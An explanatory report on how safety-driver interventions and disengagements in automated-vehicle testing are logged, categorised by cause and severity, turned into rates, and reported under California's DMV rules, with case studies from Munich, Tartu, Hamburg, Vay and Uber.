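# Safety-driver interventions as safety data for automated driving: how they are logged, categorised and biased

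## What is a safety driver's intervention, and how does it get into a log?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active. The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (all roads, all conditions). The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) applies the term ADS to Levels 3, 4 and 5. A Level 2 car can control its speed and steering, but the driver must supervise it constantly, so such products are usually called driver assistance.

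Developers test automated driving systems on public roads before the systems work reliably. A trained person, the safety driver, sits in the vehicle, supervises, and takes over when something looks wrong. The job also has other names, including "in-vehicle fallback test driver" in AVSC (2019), a best-practice guide from an industry consortium. Taking control is called an intervention. "Disengagement" is the wider term, for any end of automated mode that a rule or a study counts, whether a human or the system started it. Most of these events happen when the software could not continue or a human was unwilling to let it, which is why developers examine them for faults and outsiders count them.

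Nearly every system under test also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers intend it to work. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, describe the ODD of a service in Las Vegas as streets with a speed limit of at most 35 mph, in daylight, with no rain, snow or ice, and with a stable data connection. The limits of an ODD can be less clear than this list suggests. In a British trial of an automated minibus, overhanging vegetation that an ordinary bus driver would have brushed past impeded the vehicle until somebody cut it back. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, wondered whether the ODD assumed that vegetation would be trimmed to a certain standard. Unclear limits affect intervention counts because some studies exclude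 events outside the ODD.

### The human's job in different settings

The best-documented robotaxi test fleet is Uber's, because one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator, then investigated the operation in detail. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, new operators had three weeks of training. Uber required them to hover over the steering wheel and brake pedal whenever the car drove itself, so the job was mostly watching while ready to steer or brake at once. They could drive for up to ten hours after eight hours off duty, with a compulsory break after at most four and a half hours at the wheel.

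Some fleets put a second person in the car. The careers guide Vault describes an engineer who often sits in the passenger seat and assesses the system. Uber had removed its second operator before the crash, and according to Automotive Fleet, the NTSB found that this worsened the company's ineffective oversight. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 rides in a Munich research car that carried a safety driver and a software operator. A remote operator on call could also end automated mode or guide the vehicle.

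Operators on automated shuttles have more to do, but at lower speeds. *Aiding Automated Shuttles with Their Driving Tasks as an On-Board Operator* (Schrank, Kettwich and Oehl, 2024) covers three public trials in and around Hamburg, in which the shuttles ran at no more than 18 to 25 km/h. The shuttles had no conventional driver's seat, and operators steered with a joystick or an Xbox controller hung around the neck. In two of the trials, they had to steer around wrongly parked vehicles by hand because the shuttle could not leave its programmed path. Much of the job was pressing a button to let the shuttle continue after it had stopped at a junction or braked suddenly. Observers on 32 rides recorded between 6.4 and 30 manual interventions an hour, depending on the trial. The paper lists these button presses among typical interventions, so the figures probably include them as well as takeovers.

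The British minibus kept its driver's seat, and six experienced bus drivers took turns in it. They remained legally responsible for the vehicle and still had the ordinary duties of a bus driver. Their trainer's rule was "if in doubt, take back control".

In remote driving, a safety driver who intervenes is judging another person's driving rather than an automated system's. At Vay, the company behind the Las Vegas service, a person in a control station drives the car over a data link, using camera images, a steering wheel and pedals. While that remote driver is in training, a safety driver sits in the car. The remote driver announces each manoeuvre aloud, and the safety driver takes over if the car departs from the announcement, breaks a traffic rule or gets into a potentially unsafe position.

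Customers who use driver assistance in their own cars also produce logs, and these are far more varied. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, assembled 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. These drivers are not employed as testers, and their reasons for taking over include wanting to turn left as well as closing too fast on the car ahead.

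### Who ended automated mode, and had anyone planned it?

Researchers call it an active disengagement when a human takes control from a system that would have carried on, and a passive one when the system detects a problem and hands control back. Uber's car had a version of passive disengagement. When its software planned an extreme manoeuvre, it held back the braking for one second, alerted the driver and handed over control, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Seegert and colleagues reported only active disengagements, explaining that their system could not detect when it was outside its limits.

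In practice, it is not always clear whether the human or the system ended automated driving. Three of the thirty events in Munich began when the interface between the software and the vehicle failed, twice in the middle of a steering manoeuvre. A human took over each time, but it would be odd to say that the human ended automated driving.

Some takeovers are planned. At the University of Tartu in Estonia, safety drivers routinely took the wheel at give-way junctions, when a pedestrian was about to cross, on roads with a speed limit above 50 km/h (the car's legal maximum in automated mode), and wherever the car had to turn back, because it could not reverse by itself. They made unplanned takeovers when an obstacle was in the way, when the car lost track of its position, or when they felt that something was unsafe. In *Automating the Classification of Disengagements Using Convolutional Neural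 Networks*, Hein (2025) used 160 disengagements from that car, and her table lists 108 as unplanned and 52 as planned. Counting all of them gives a total 48% higher than counting only the unplanned ones.

Some takeovers made out of habit fit neither description well. One operator of the British minibus told interviewers that the bus braked harshly near an old power station, so he often took over just before it got there. No instruction called for these takeovers, but the need for them hardly surprised him.

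### From the road to the published figure

In one of the Munich events, the perception software lost track of a bus ahead, and the planning software accelerated the car towards it. When a safety driver takes over after such an error, several people handle the record before the takeover is counted in the statistics.

The safety driver first decides whether to intervene, alone and within seconds. If the driver does nothing, automated mode continues and a log built from takeovers gets no entry, however bad the situation was. A missed intervention can be found only through another source, such as a crash report or a search of the full recording. A driver who intervenes usually uses the brake, the steering wheel, the accelerator or a button. On the British minibus, drivers mostly used the brake.

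The vehicle's logic then determines when automated mode ends, which may not be when the human acts. Wang and Zhou compared the two times in takeovers that involved braking or steering. In 65.6% of them, the driver had started to act while the assistance was still on. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, but data logged at the moment the mode ends can already include some of the human's braking, which an analyst could mistake for the system's. Other inputs leave less evidence in the log. A driver who cancels with a button or stalk may not touch a pedal. In some cars, pressing the accelerator overrides the system without switching it off, so a search for mode changes would miss the event.

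Someone also has to write the search that finds takeovers in the log. In Tartu a script looks for the switch from automatic to manual in the log's drive-mode column; in Munich the analysts used the state of the vehicle interface. Wang and Zhou required a minimum time in each mode, bridged gaps of less than a second and merged rapid repeats. These are sensible precautions against electronic flicker, but they also remove any real takeover too brief to meet the thresholds the analysts chose.

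Analysts can tell what the car sensed and did around an intervention only if the recording survives. The Tartu car logged 136 data streams, in files of 20 to 70 gigabytes each. Four of the 31 test rides had files that were corrupt or could not be processed, so every takeover on those rides was lost to the analysis. Analysts then cut a short window from the recording. Wang and Zhou kept ten seconds on either side of the mode change. Hein kept the five seconds before it, a length she chose partly to save computer memory. Both windows are too short to show that a driver had been uneasy for half a minute, so the takeover would look like a reaction to whatever happened last.

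Sensor data don't record why the safety driver intervened, so many operators ask for a note. In Waymo's truck tests, according to the consultancy Advanced Fleet Management Consulting, a technician on board flags discrepancies as they occur, and engineers review them overnight against the test driver's observations. Shuttle operators around Hamburg described simpler methods, with a paper folder in one trial and voice messages and photographs sent by phone in another.

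When a Tesla customer takes over from Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance product, the car's screen shows "Why did you intervene?" with the answers Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical (Tesla North, *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design*, 2026). The prompt used to vanish after a few seconds. Electrek reported that an update made it stay until the driver taps an answer or records a voice note, which should reduce the number of blanks but may not improve the answers. According to ArenaEV, the choices do not always fit and drivers often pick one at random. That is a news site's impression, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

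The Munich team, by contrast, used no driver notes. The team thought this reduced bias from after-the-fact commentary, but conceded that it also lost information about what the driver had perceived at the time.

An analyst then interprets the event. In Munich, an expert annotator replayed the scene before each takeover, judged how serious it was, traced the chain of causes and named a root cause, which for the lost bus was perception. The annotator judged six of the thirty interventions unnecessary because the system had been driving safely and legally. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are subjective. Hans and Adamy, who classified Vay's events from video, could identify the remote driver's mistake but could not establish whether it would have led to danger if the safety driver had not intervened.

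Then somebody decides whether the event counts, and this decision can change the total a great deal. Hans and Adamy analysed 183 disengagements after excluding every case they attributed to a technical failure or to another road user's misbehaviour, all driving outside the ODD and all special system tests. These exclusions are right for their question, which was how remote drivers learn. Wang and Zhou wanted to study lane keeping and car following, so they removed takeovers that led into a turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light, which reduced 16,446 events to 6,206. Seegert and colleagues excluded planned exits and two whole rides on which they knew the object detection was not working. None of this is concealment, but a reader who sees only the final count cannot tell how many takeovers the people in the vehicles made.

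Companies that test automated vehicles in California must report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* form has one row per disengagement, with the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who or what initiated it (the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and a description of the facts behind it. The California Code of Regulations requires the description to be in plain language that a non-technical person can follow. Company staff write it, and most outsiders have to rely on it because they won't see the recording.

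### Turning a count into a rate

A count means little until somebody divides it by the amount of driving. With n disengagements over a distance D and a time T, both in automated mode, the two usual rates are:

- rate per distance = n / D
- rate per time = n / T

The Munich car had 30 disengagements in 236 km and 378 minutes (6.3 hours), or 30 / 236 = 0.127 per kilometre and 30 / 6.3 = 4.76 per hour. Newspapers prefer the inverse of the distance rate, D / n, which is 7.9 km (4.9 miles) per disengagement. Excluding the six unnecessary interventions raises that figure by a quarter, to 9.8 km, even though the rides and the software are the same.

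The rates per kilometre and per hour differ by a factor of average speed, so they can rank operations differently or exaggerate a gap between them. Vay recorded 183 disengagements in 14,292 km and about 648 hours of remote driving, or one every 78 km. Its rate was about ten times lower than Munich's per kilometre but about seventeen times lower per hour, because Vay's cars drove more slowly. Neither ratio is much evidence of which vehicle was safer. Vay's count covers the mistakes of human trainees driving in daylight on streets limited to 35 mph, after the exclusions above. The Munich count includes both a prototype's failures and its safety driver's doubts, on a route with a motorway-speed section.

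## How are interventions sorted into categories?

Analysts usually sort interventions before drawing conclusions from them, because a disengagement rate weights them all equally. Of the Munich car's 30 disengagements, for example, two happened because the software lost control of the steering mid-manoeuvre, and six happened although nothing was wrong with the car's driving. Analysts sort interventions by who ended automated mode, which part of the system failed, what was happening on the road, or how badly things would have gone without the takeover.

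### Who ended automated mode

Sorting interventions by whether the system or the driver initiated them takes the least data, because the analyst needs only one fact about each event. In *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018) sorted the disengagements in the first reports that manufacturers filed in California, covering September 2014 to November 2015, into passive and active ones. They listed hardware issues, software failures, weather and road surface as causes of passive disengagements, which the system requests. For active disengagements, which the driver starts unprompted, they listed software limitations, hardware issues, emergencies and precautionary interventions.

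Lv and colleagues identify the companies only by letter, but Company A's mileage, by far the highest, matches the figure for Google in *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), which used the same reports. Google's drivers initiated 69 of its 341 disengagements, and the system initiated the other 272. Software accounted for more than 80% of passive disengagements and more than 75% of active ones, so whether a disengagement was passive or active indicates little about what went wrong.

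Lv and colleagues thought the split between passive and active disengagements indicated how mature a system was. They argued that developers first fix the failures a system can detect, and that the active disengagements that remain point to harder problems. Google's passive disengagements did fall during 2015, while its active ones stayed below ten a month. But the split also depends on how well a system monitors itself. The Munich prototype could not detect when it was outside its limits, so all its disengagements count as active, even though it was clearly not a mature system.

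*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) gives a better idea of how much self-monitoring matters by cross-tabulating initiator and cause for 9,511 disengagements in California's reports for 2014 to 2020. Test drivers started 82% of all disengagements, 97% of those caused by faults in control (the part of the system that carries out the steering and braking) and 65% of those caused by faults in planning. A planner can raise an alarm when it runs out of time, but the system may have no internal sign of a fault when the car brakes a little late. Apple, for example, described one disengagement that its system started as "Motion planning timed out".

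Dixit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the monthly rates of automatic and manual disengagements at Google and Mercedes-Benz. They attributed it mainly to trust, arguing that drivers who have seen the system disengage are quicker to take over. Trust may explain the correlation, but a month of bad software or difficult roads would also raise both rates.

### Which part of the system failed

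Developers can sort interventions by the software module at fault, which tells them what to repair. In a conventional design, localisation estimates where the car is, perception detects the objects, lanes and signals around it, and prediction estimates what other road users will do. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into steering, braking and acceleration. To identify the module at fault, an analyst needs recordings of each module's inputs and outputs, which outsiders rarely have.

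Seegert and colleagues had such recordings because the Munich car was their own. The car, a Volkswagen Multivan, ran an adapted version of the open-source driving system Autoware Universe. They tested it on four consecutive days in September 2025, on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km with 13 traffic lights, two roundabouts and one left turn across oncoming traffic. Six of the 26 rides had no disengagement and none had more than three. The annotator gave each event a single root cause.

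| Root cause | Events | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | 40% | The software lost track of an object that was still there (8), read a red light as green or off (3), or failed to detect a green light (1) |
| Planning | 8 | 26.7% | The car got stuck behind vehicles standing in its lane (6), or reacted too late to a vehicle hidden behind another (2) |
| Human | 6 | 20% | The safety driver took over while the car was driving safely and legally |
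| Hardware | 3 | 10% | The interface between the software and the vehicle failed |
| Localisation | 1 | 3.3% | The car's estimate of its position drifted by about 2 m on the motorway-speed section |

Sorting disengagements by situation is far more useful to a developer than an overall rate. The car passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement, a success rate of 98.7%. But it met about 12 lights per ride, so the four failures in 26 rides amount to one every six or seven rides.

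The weak point of this approach is that it assigns each intervention a single root cause. In one of the planning cases, the car was turning left and a bus hid an oncoming vehicle that had right of way. By the time the software could detect the vehicle, the car could no longer brake enough. The annotator blamed planning, reasoning that perception could not detect a vehicle behind a bus and that the planner should have allowed for hidden traffic. That is defensible, but someone else might blame the choice of route, or the team's decision to switch off two Autoware modules meant for hidden road users and for intersections. The team did so because one module handled only pedestrians and the other was not good enough for the route. *Automated vehicles' safety* (Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi, 2025) considers organisational factors alongside technological, environmental and human ones, which would at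 least provide a category for such decisions.

The classification of the localisation case is also uncertain. Seegert and colleagues could not establish whether the sensor or the processing of its data was at fault, but they suspected a bad satellite measurement because the drift happened only once. They classify sensor failures as hardware failures, so the event could arguably have gone in that category.

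Module labels also assume that the system has modules. Silva, Yasmin and Shoker (2026) point out in *CRASH* that manufacturers' designs range from modular to end-to-end, where a single network may turn sensor data into driving commands, and that this variety makes investigations hard to standardise. An end-to-end system may have no separate planner to label as the cause. Remote driving needs different categories, based on the remote driver's mistakes.

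### What was happening on the road

Many reports give a cause outside the car. Dixit and colleagues counted poor road infrastructure, other road users, construction zones and weather among the causes companies gave. According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, in the 2019 reports Mercedes-Benz mentioned sun glare, Valeo construction zones, WeRide small debris in the road and Nullmax "too big rain".

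Labels for outside circumstances, such as weather or roadworks, require only a witness or a camera, and they help anyone who has to choose a route or repaint a road. But an outside circumstance and a system failure can both cause the same intervention. If glare keeps a camera from detecting a red light, the cause is both weather and perception. Most human drivers get past roadworks without incident, so calling roadworks the cause leaves out that the system could not cope with them.

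The share of disengagements attributed to factors outside the automated driving system depends heavily on how the analyst defines that category. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study of California's 2022 and 2023 reports, attributed about 1% of disengagements to such factors. An earlier analysis by Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, which the study summarises, attributed 12% to the environment and other road users. Different years and companies explain some of the gap. But the 2024 study also had a prediction category, for cases where the system misjudged what another road user would do, and this could include many events that would have been attributed to the other road user under the earlier scheme.

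Video does not always show why an event happened either. Hong, Klauer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Tools for Low-Speed Automated Vehicle (LSAV) Transit Readiness of the Area*, used five cameras to study a shuttle in Merrifield, Virginia. They distinguished emergency stops, in which the system braked hard automatically, from soft stops, which the operator started, and circumventions, in which the operator steered around an obstacle by hand. Oncoming traffic, parked vehicles and pedestrians were common reasons, but the coders had to label many events "other" or "unknown" because they had no data from the shuttle's own software. They called an emergency stop valid if they could see an obstacle or threat in the video and invalid if they could not. Hong and colleagues suggested that invalid stops may still have been caused by changes in roadside foliage, sensor malfunctions or system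 defects.

Their categories also overlap in time. A circumvention usually followed a stop, so one double-parked van could add two events to the total.

### How serious it would have been

None of these schemes separates a near-crash from a nuisance. Engineers often judge severity by measures such as time to collision, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes course or speed. Such measures don't help with a car that has stopped safely behind a parked van and cannot get going again. Seegert and colleagues therefore defined five levels:

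- Critical safety failure: without the intervention, an accident was highly probable, for instance a collision or a departure from the road.
- Precautionary (recoverable): the safety driver perceived a threat and the system was indeed misbehaving for a limited time, but it would probably have recovered by itself.
- Regulatory violation: the intervention only prevented a breach of traffic rules, with no immediate physical danger.
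- Operational deadlock: the car had stopped safely but could not plan a way to continue.
- False positive: the driver intervened out of discomfort or caution, and later analysis found that the system was operating safely and legally.

The six unnecessary interventions in Munich were the false positives. An annotator needs the system's logs and internal state to assign any of the levels. Even then, assigning the top two levels requires predicting what would have happened without the intervention.

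The Munich log shows how much the choice of levels can change a rate. Seegert and colleagues do not total the critical failures in their text, but their case descriptions imply between 3 and 13. At least three were critical: the two interface failures during steering, which nearly took the car into the edge of the road, and the position drift at motorway speed. Another 17 events clearly belonged in other categories, with three red-light errors, eight deadlocks and six unnecessary interventions. The other ten, eight lost objects and two hidden vehicles, could each be critical or recoverable.

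| What counts | Events | Events per km | Km per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disengagements | 30 | 0.127 | 7.9 |
| All except unnecessary interventions | 24 | 0.102 | 9.8 |
| Critical failures only, upper limit | 13 | 0.055 | 18 |
| Critical failures only, lower limit | 3 | 0.013 | 79 |

The same rides in the same car give between 7.9 and 79 km per event, depending on which events are counted. The figure in the bottom row is also uncertain because it is based on only three events. If critical failures occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for their average number over the same distance is 0.6 to 8.8.

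Publishing only the critical failures would leave out the three occasions on which the car misread a red light. These are classed as regulatory violations, a level that assumes no immediate danger, but whether a misread red light is dangerous depends largely on whether anyone is crossing. *Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, makes a similar point about systems that grade events by measured motion, such as hard braking. Any threshold will misclassify some events, and behaviour below it can still lead to a severe collision in unfavourable circumstances. Google used a broader definition when it replayed its 69 driver takeovers in a simulator. According to Dixit and colleagues, 13 would have ended in a collision, but Google also treated the other 56 as safety-critical, for reasons that included traffic lights and breaches of traffic law.

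An intervention at the bottom level was unnecessary in hindsight, but it may still have been the right decision given what the driver knew. Five of the six unnecessary interventions in Munich happened as the car approached an object it had detected, and the sixth happened at a traffic light's stop line. Seegert and colleagues concluded that the safety driver lacked trust in the system and that the car should do more to convey how confident it was. They may be right, but the software lost track of already detected objects eight times in the same 236 km, so a driver approaching a stationary car could not know whether it would happen again.

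Nobody can check this, because the team did not debrief the drivers. Seegert and colleagues suggest adding short notes or audio from the moment of the takeover, and objective measures such as time to collision for the conflicts. They also caution against generalising from one route and a few rides.

### Classifying thousands of written descriptions

Khan and colleagues could use only the companies' written descriptions of California's disengagements in 2022 and 2023. The 14,778 reports contained only 542 distinct descriptions, because companies reuse the same wording. Safety drivers wrote the descriptions from their employers' prompts, which varied widely in detail.

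Khan and colleagues used these descriptions to build a typology with seven categories and 38 more specific attributes. Six categories cover the automated driving system: localisation, perception, prediction, planning, control, and "system", which covers hardware, software and performance problems. The seventh is for factors outside the system, such as construction zones or another driver's illegal manoeuvre. They also considered a category for communication with other road users but dropped it because the descriptions contained nothing about it. They note that the attributes generally describe what the system did inadequately, and that the descriptions are too limited to reveal root causes.

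Across both years, prediction was the most common cause, at 24% of the reports whose cause was known, followed by planning at 21%, system and perception at 17% each, control at 11% and localisation at 9%. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Khan and colleagues put 25% of Apple's reports under prediction in the first year and 60% in the second, or roughly 3,400 of the 3,500 prediction reports in the whole dataset. Prediction's first place in California therefore largely reflects how Apple described its disengagements, and doesn't show that predicting other road users is the hardest problem in automated driving.

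The trend is also hard to interpret. Planning's share of reports fell from 30% in 2022 to 9% in 2023 overall, and from 32% to 8% among Apple's reports. Apple's software may have changed, but Khan and colleagues also noticed changes in the companies' prompts between the two years, so Apple's drivers may simply have had different phrases to choose from.

Categorising descriptions by hand is slow, so Khan and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They used the hand-labelled descriptions from 2022 as examples and those from 2023 as the test. For each 2023 description, a program found the 2022 descriptions closest in meaning and added them to the prompt with their categories. With 80 such examples, Google's Gemini Pro matched the human labels for 95% of all reports. A much smaller model, phi-2, matched 79% with 40 examples, and two older statistical classifiers matched 53% and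 35%.

The 95% figure is inflated because some descriptions appear in hundreds of reports, so one correct answer can count hundreds of times. If each distinct description counts once, Gemini Pro's agreement drops to 78%, which is a better guide to how it would handle a new company's wording. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably read the descriptions better, but they could not recover what the drivers left out.

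Some of the models' errors may come from the category scheme. Both models tended to assign "control" or "other road users" where the human label was "planning" or "prediction", and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the human labels may be inconsistent or that the categories may overlap too much. The categories do overlap, since the typology lists "lane detection issue" under both localisation and perception.

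Other researchers have divided the work between people and software differently. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to mark the words in a description that state a cause or an effect. It reached an F1 score of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's marks that are correct with the share of all correct marks that it finds. A version that also had to categorise the cause in the same step reached only 0.75. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used an algorithm to group the 2023 descriptions by similarity and then named each group by hand. With this method, the analyst doesn't need to define categories in advance, but someone still has to decide what each group is about.

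### Would two people choose the same label?

Agreement is high when people copy or mark text. For *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California* (Sinha, Chand and colleagues, 2021), two authors independently transferred the state's reports into spreadsheets, and fewer than 2% of the entries conflicted. Zhang and colleagues had three student workers tag causes and effects word by word, and a scoring method based on their agreement gave each of them more than 0.97 out of 1. These figures show that people can agree on what a description says, but not that they would agree on why a car disengaged.

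The closest evidence on that question comes from crashes. Silva and colleagues built a language-model tool that reads crash reports filed with the US road safety regulator, and five researchers from their own group checked its answers on 50 cases. The reviewers marked each answer correct, incorrect or impossible to judge, and they agreed with each other only 53% to 67% of the time, depending on the question. The tool scored 86% on whether the automated vehicle had contributed to the crash but 46% on which subsystem had failed. These scores are generous, because an answer counted as correct if a single reviewer accepted it. On the subsystem question, up to 68% of the cases held too little information for a definite judgement. California's disengagement descriptions are often a single phrase, so they are unlikely to be easier to categorise.

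Richer data help, but coders can still disagree about what caused an event. In Seacrist's *In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, two coders classified crashes of human-driven cars recorded during a study of everyday driving. They agreed on the critical factor in 73% of the crashes and on the full list of contributing factors in 24%.

Raw percentages also include agreement by chance. The standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who assigned Munich's five root causes at random, in the annotator's proportions, would agree on 28% of the events (0.40² + 0.267² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.033²). If two real coders agreed on 60%, kappa would be (0.60 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.44, which most researchers would call moderate. The real figure for Munich is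 unknown because only one person labelled the events. Nobody seems to have published a test in which several people independently judge the cause and severity of the same disengagements from full recordings.

Labels that refer to the driver's state of mind are the most open to judgement. "Precautionary" has at least three meanings in this literature. In Munich it means that the system was behaving incorrectly but would have recovered. Lv and colleagues used it for takeovers to avoid a construction zone or give a cyclist extra room, where the system may have done nothing wrong. Uber described one of its disengagements in March 2018 as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which covers almost any reason a driver could have.

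Studies also categorise discomfort differently. Lv and colleagues classified a case in which the car "moved uncomfortably close to a parked car" under software limitations, attributing it to the machine. Zhang and colleagues put discomfort and lack of trust in a test-driver category under human factors. That category contains 1,534 of their 9,511 disengagements, or 16%. Seegert and colleagues assigned an event to the human only if they could find no provable system failure, so the number of events assigned to humans depends partly on how much the car recorded.

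Drivers' own accounts are also hard to categorise. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance and sorts their explanations of why it disengaged into 35 subcategories. The largest group, with 17 subcategories, covers how users perceived the automation, including erratic steering and the expectation that it was about to fail. These users were customers, not trained safety drivers, but the same problem arises with safety drivers, because if a driver takes over before an expected failure, there is no failure in the log. An analyst can in good faith call that takeover a system fault, a precaution or an unnecessary intervention, so a company could lower its count just by changing the label.

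Some labels are too broad for analysts to use. Khan and colleagues report that Boggs, Arvin and Khattak started with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and removed about 147,000 because two companies had described every human-initiated disengagement as "operator takeover". After further exclusions, 5,731 were left to classify, or 3.6% of the original total.

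## What have companies had to report, and what did the reports show?

Most of the disengagements that researchers have classified became public because California required companies to report them. A 2012 state law allowed companies to test automated vehicles on public roads with a driver, and the DMV's first testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the California Code of Regulations. From then on, every company with a testing permit had to keep data on its disengagements and report to the DMV once a year. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, noted in its coverage of the 2019 figures that Arizona and Florida had become centres of testing partly because they had no disclosure requirements.

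### What counted as a disengagement

The duty covered only some switches from automated to manual driving. The California Code of Regulations' section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode either because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the test driver to switch the mode off and take control at once. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, also quotes the wording for driverless vehicles, for which the second reason was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation.

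Companies therefore had to report a takeover when a test driver grabbed the wheel as the car drifted towards a kerb, but not when the driver switched to manual to park at the end of a shift. In less obvious cases, the company had to decide whether safety had required the takeover, and the definition set no threshold.

Groups outside the industry raised concerns about this early on. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its rules on testing without a driver, the AAA motoring clubs urged the department to make reports of disengagements and crashes more specific and consistent. The consumer advocacy group Consumer Watchdog hoped that a standard form would make companies easier to compare. The form that companies were given set the columns but let each company decide what to enter.

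The reporting requirement also did not cover commercial service. In 2018 the DMV introduced permits for testing without a driver and for deployment, the stage at which a company may charge passengers. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports covered only testing on the state's public roads with systems at Level 3 or above, so they left out driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation and under a deployment permit.

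Under this exemption, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did not have to include most of its driving in its disengagement reports. The California State Assembly paper says Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers. Waymo's report for the twelve months to November 2025 covers 3.3 million miles. AB 3061, a bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have extended disengagement reports to deployed vehicles from July 2025, but deployment was still exempt in February 2026.

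### The headline figures and the companies' objections

Journalists and companies soon turned the reports into a single number, miles per disengagement. In February 2019 Waymo announced on its blog that its figure had risen from 5,600 to 11,000 miles. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, wrote in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) that only the numbers from Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suggested real capability.

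A year later, Claims Journal reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, whose figure had risen by 134%. Zoox, then a start-up, had one disengagement about every 1,700 miles. The 62 companies that had to report had driven nearly 2.9 million miles in autonomous mode.

Other figures from the same year show that a disengagement rate can mean little. Apple's average rose from about one mile per disengagement to 118, while the company sharply cut its test mileage. A change in what Apple tested or counted is a more plausible explanation than a hundredfold improvement in its software within a year. Tesla reported no disengagements, but its only reported drive was 12 miles around its headquarters, which is too short to judge the system by.

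By then, Waymo and Cruise were publicly objecting to the disengagement metric, even though both were at the top of the table. Waymo, which had publicised its improvement a year earlier, wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights into the capabilities of the Waymo Driver". Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, called the report "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". He said it was a myth that disengagements show whether a vehicle is ready for commercial service, and suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead.

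Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving team and now ran the developer Aurora, worried that safety drivers might feel pressure if the company or the public judged by the disengagement rate. He said they might think "I don't know if I want to just engage at that moment". "Engage" could mean switching the automation on or stepping in to correct it, and reluctance to do either would lower the rate. Urmson gave no measurements to support his concern. He also had a commercial reason to play down road tests, since Aurora had driven only 13,429 miles in autonomous mode that year and was moving its testing into simulation.

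Templeton's objections were more practical. Companies train safety drivers to take over whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, so many takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. The software also switches itself off when one of its many internal checks fails, and most of those failures would have done no harm. Waymo replayed its disengagements in a simulator to find the ones that mattered. It called the public disengagement figure uninformative, but according to Robohub it had not published the better figure, its number of necessary interventions, for a long time.

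Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in automated vehicles, made a similar complaint to Claims Journal. He thought some of the companies' objections were valid but others were "disingenuous", because the companies had not adequately explained the circumstances of each disengagement, though they could have. Khan and colleagues later found that companies reuse the same few hundred descriptions, which supports his complaint.

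A DMV spokesman said in 2020 that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology, because companies test in different places and conditions and with different aims.

### The last full year

The DMV released the last full set of disengagement reports on 20 February 2026. The reports cover 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, when companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in autonomous mode. About 4.19 million of those miles were driverless, according to the California State Assembly. A driverless car has no safety driver to take over out of caution, so dividing all disengagements by all 9 million miles mixes two kinds of test.

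Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives figures for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro, which was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, had reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles the year before, or one every 2,044 miles. Its disengagements per mile had therefore more than tripled. Consumer Watchdog concluded that Nuro had done very little testing, with "such unsuccessful results", and that Uber was about to put unproven technology on the road. The group was also campaigning against a ballot measure that it described as an attempt by Uber to limit its liability.

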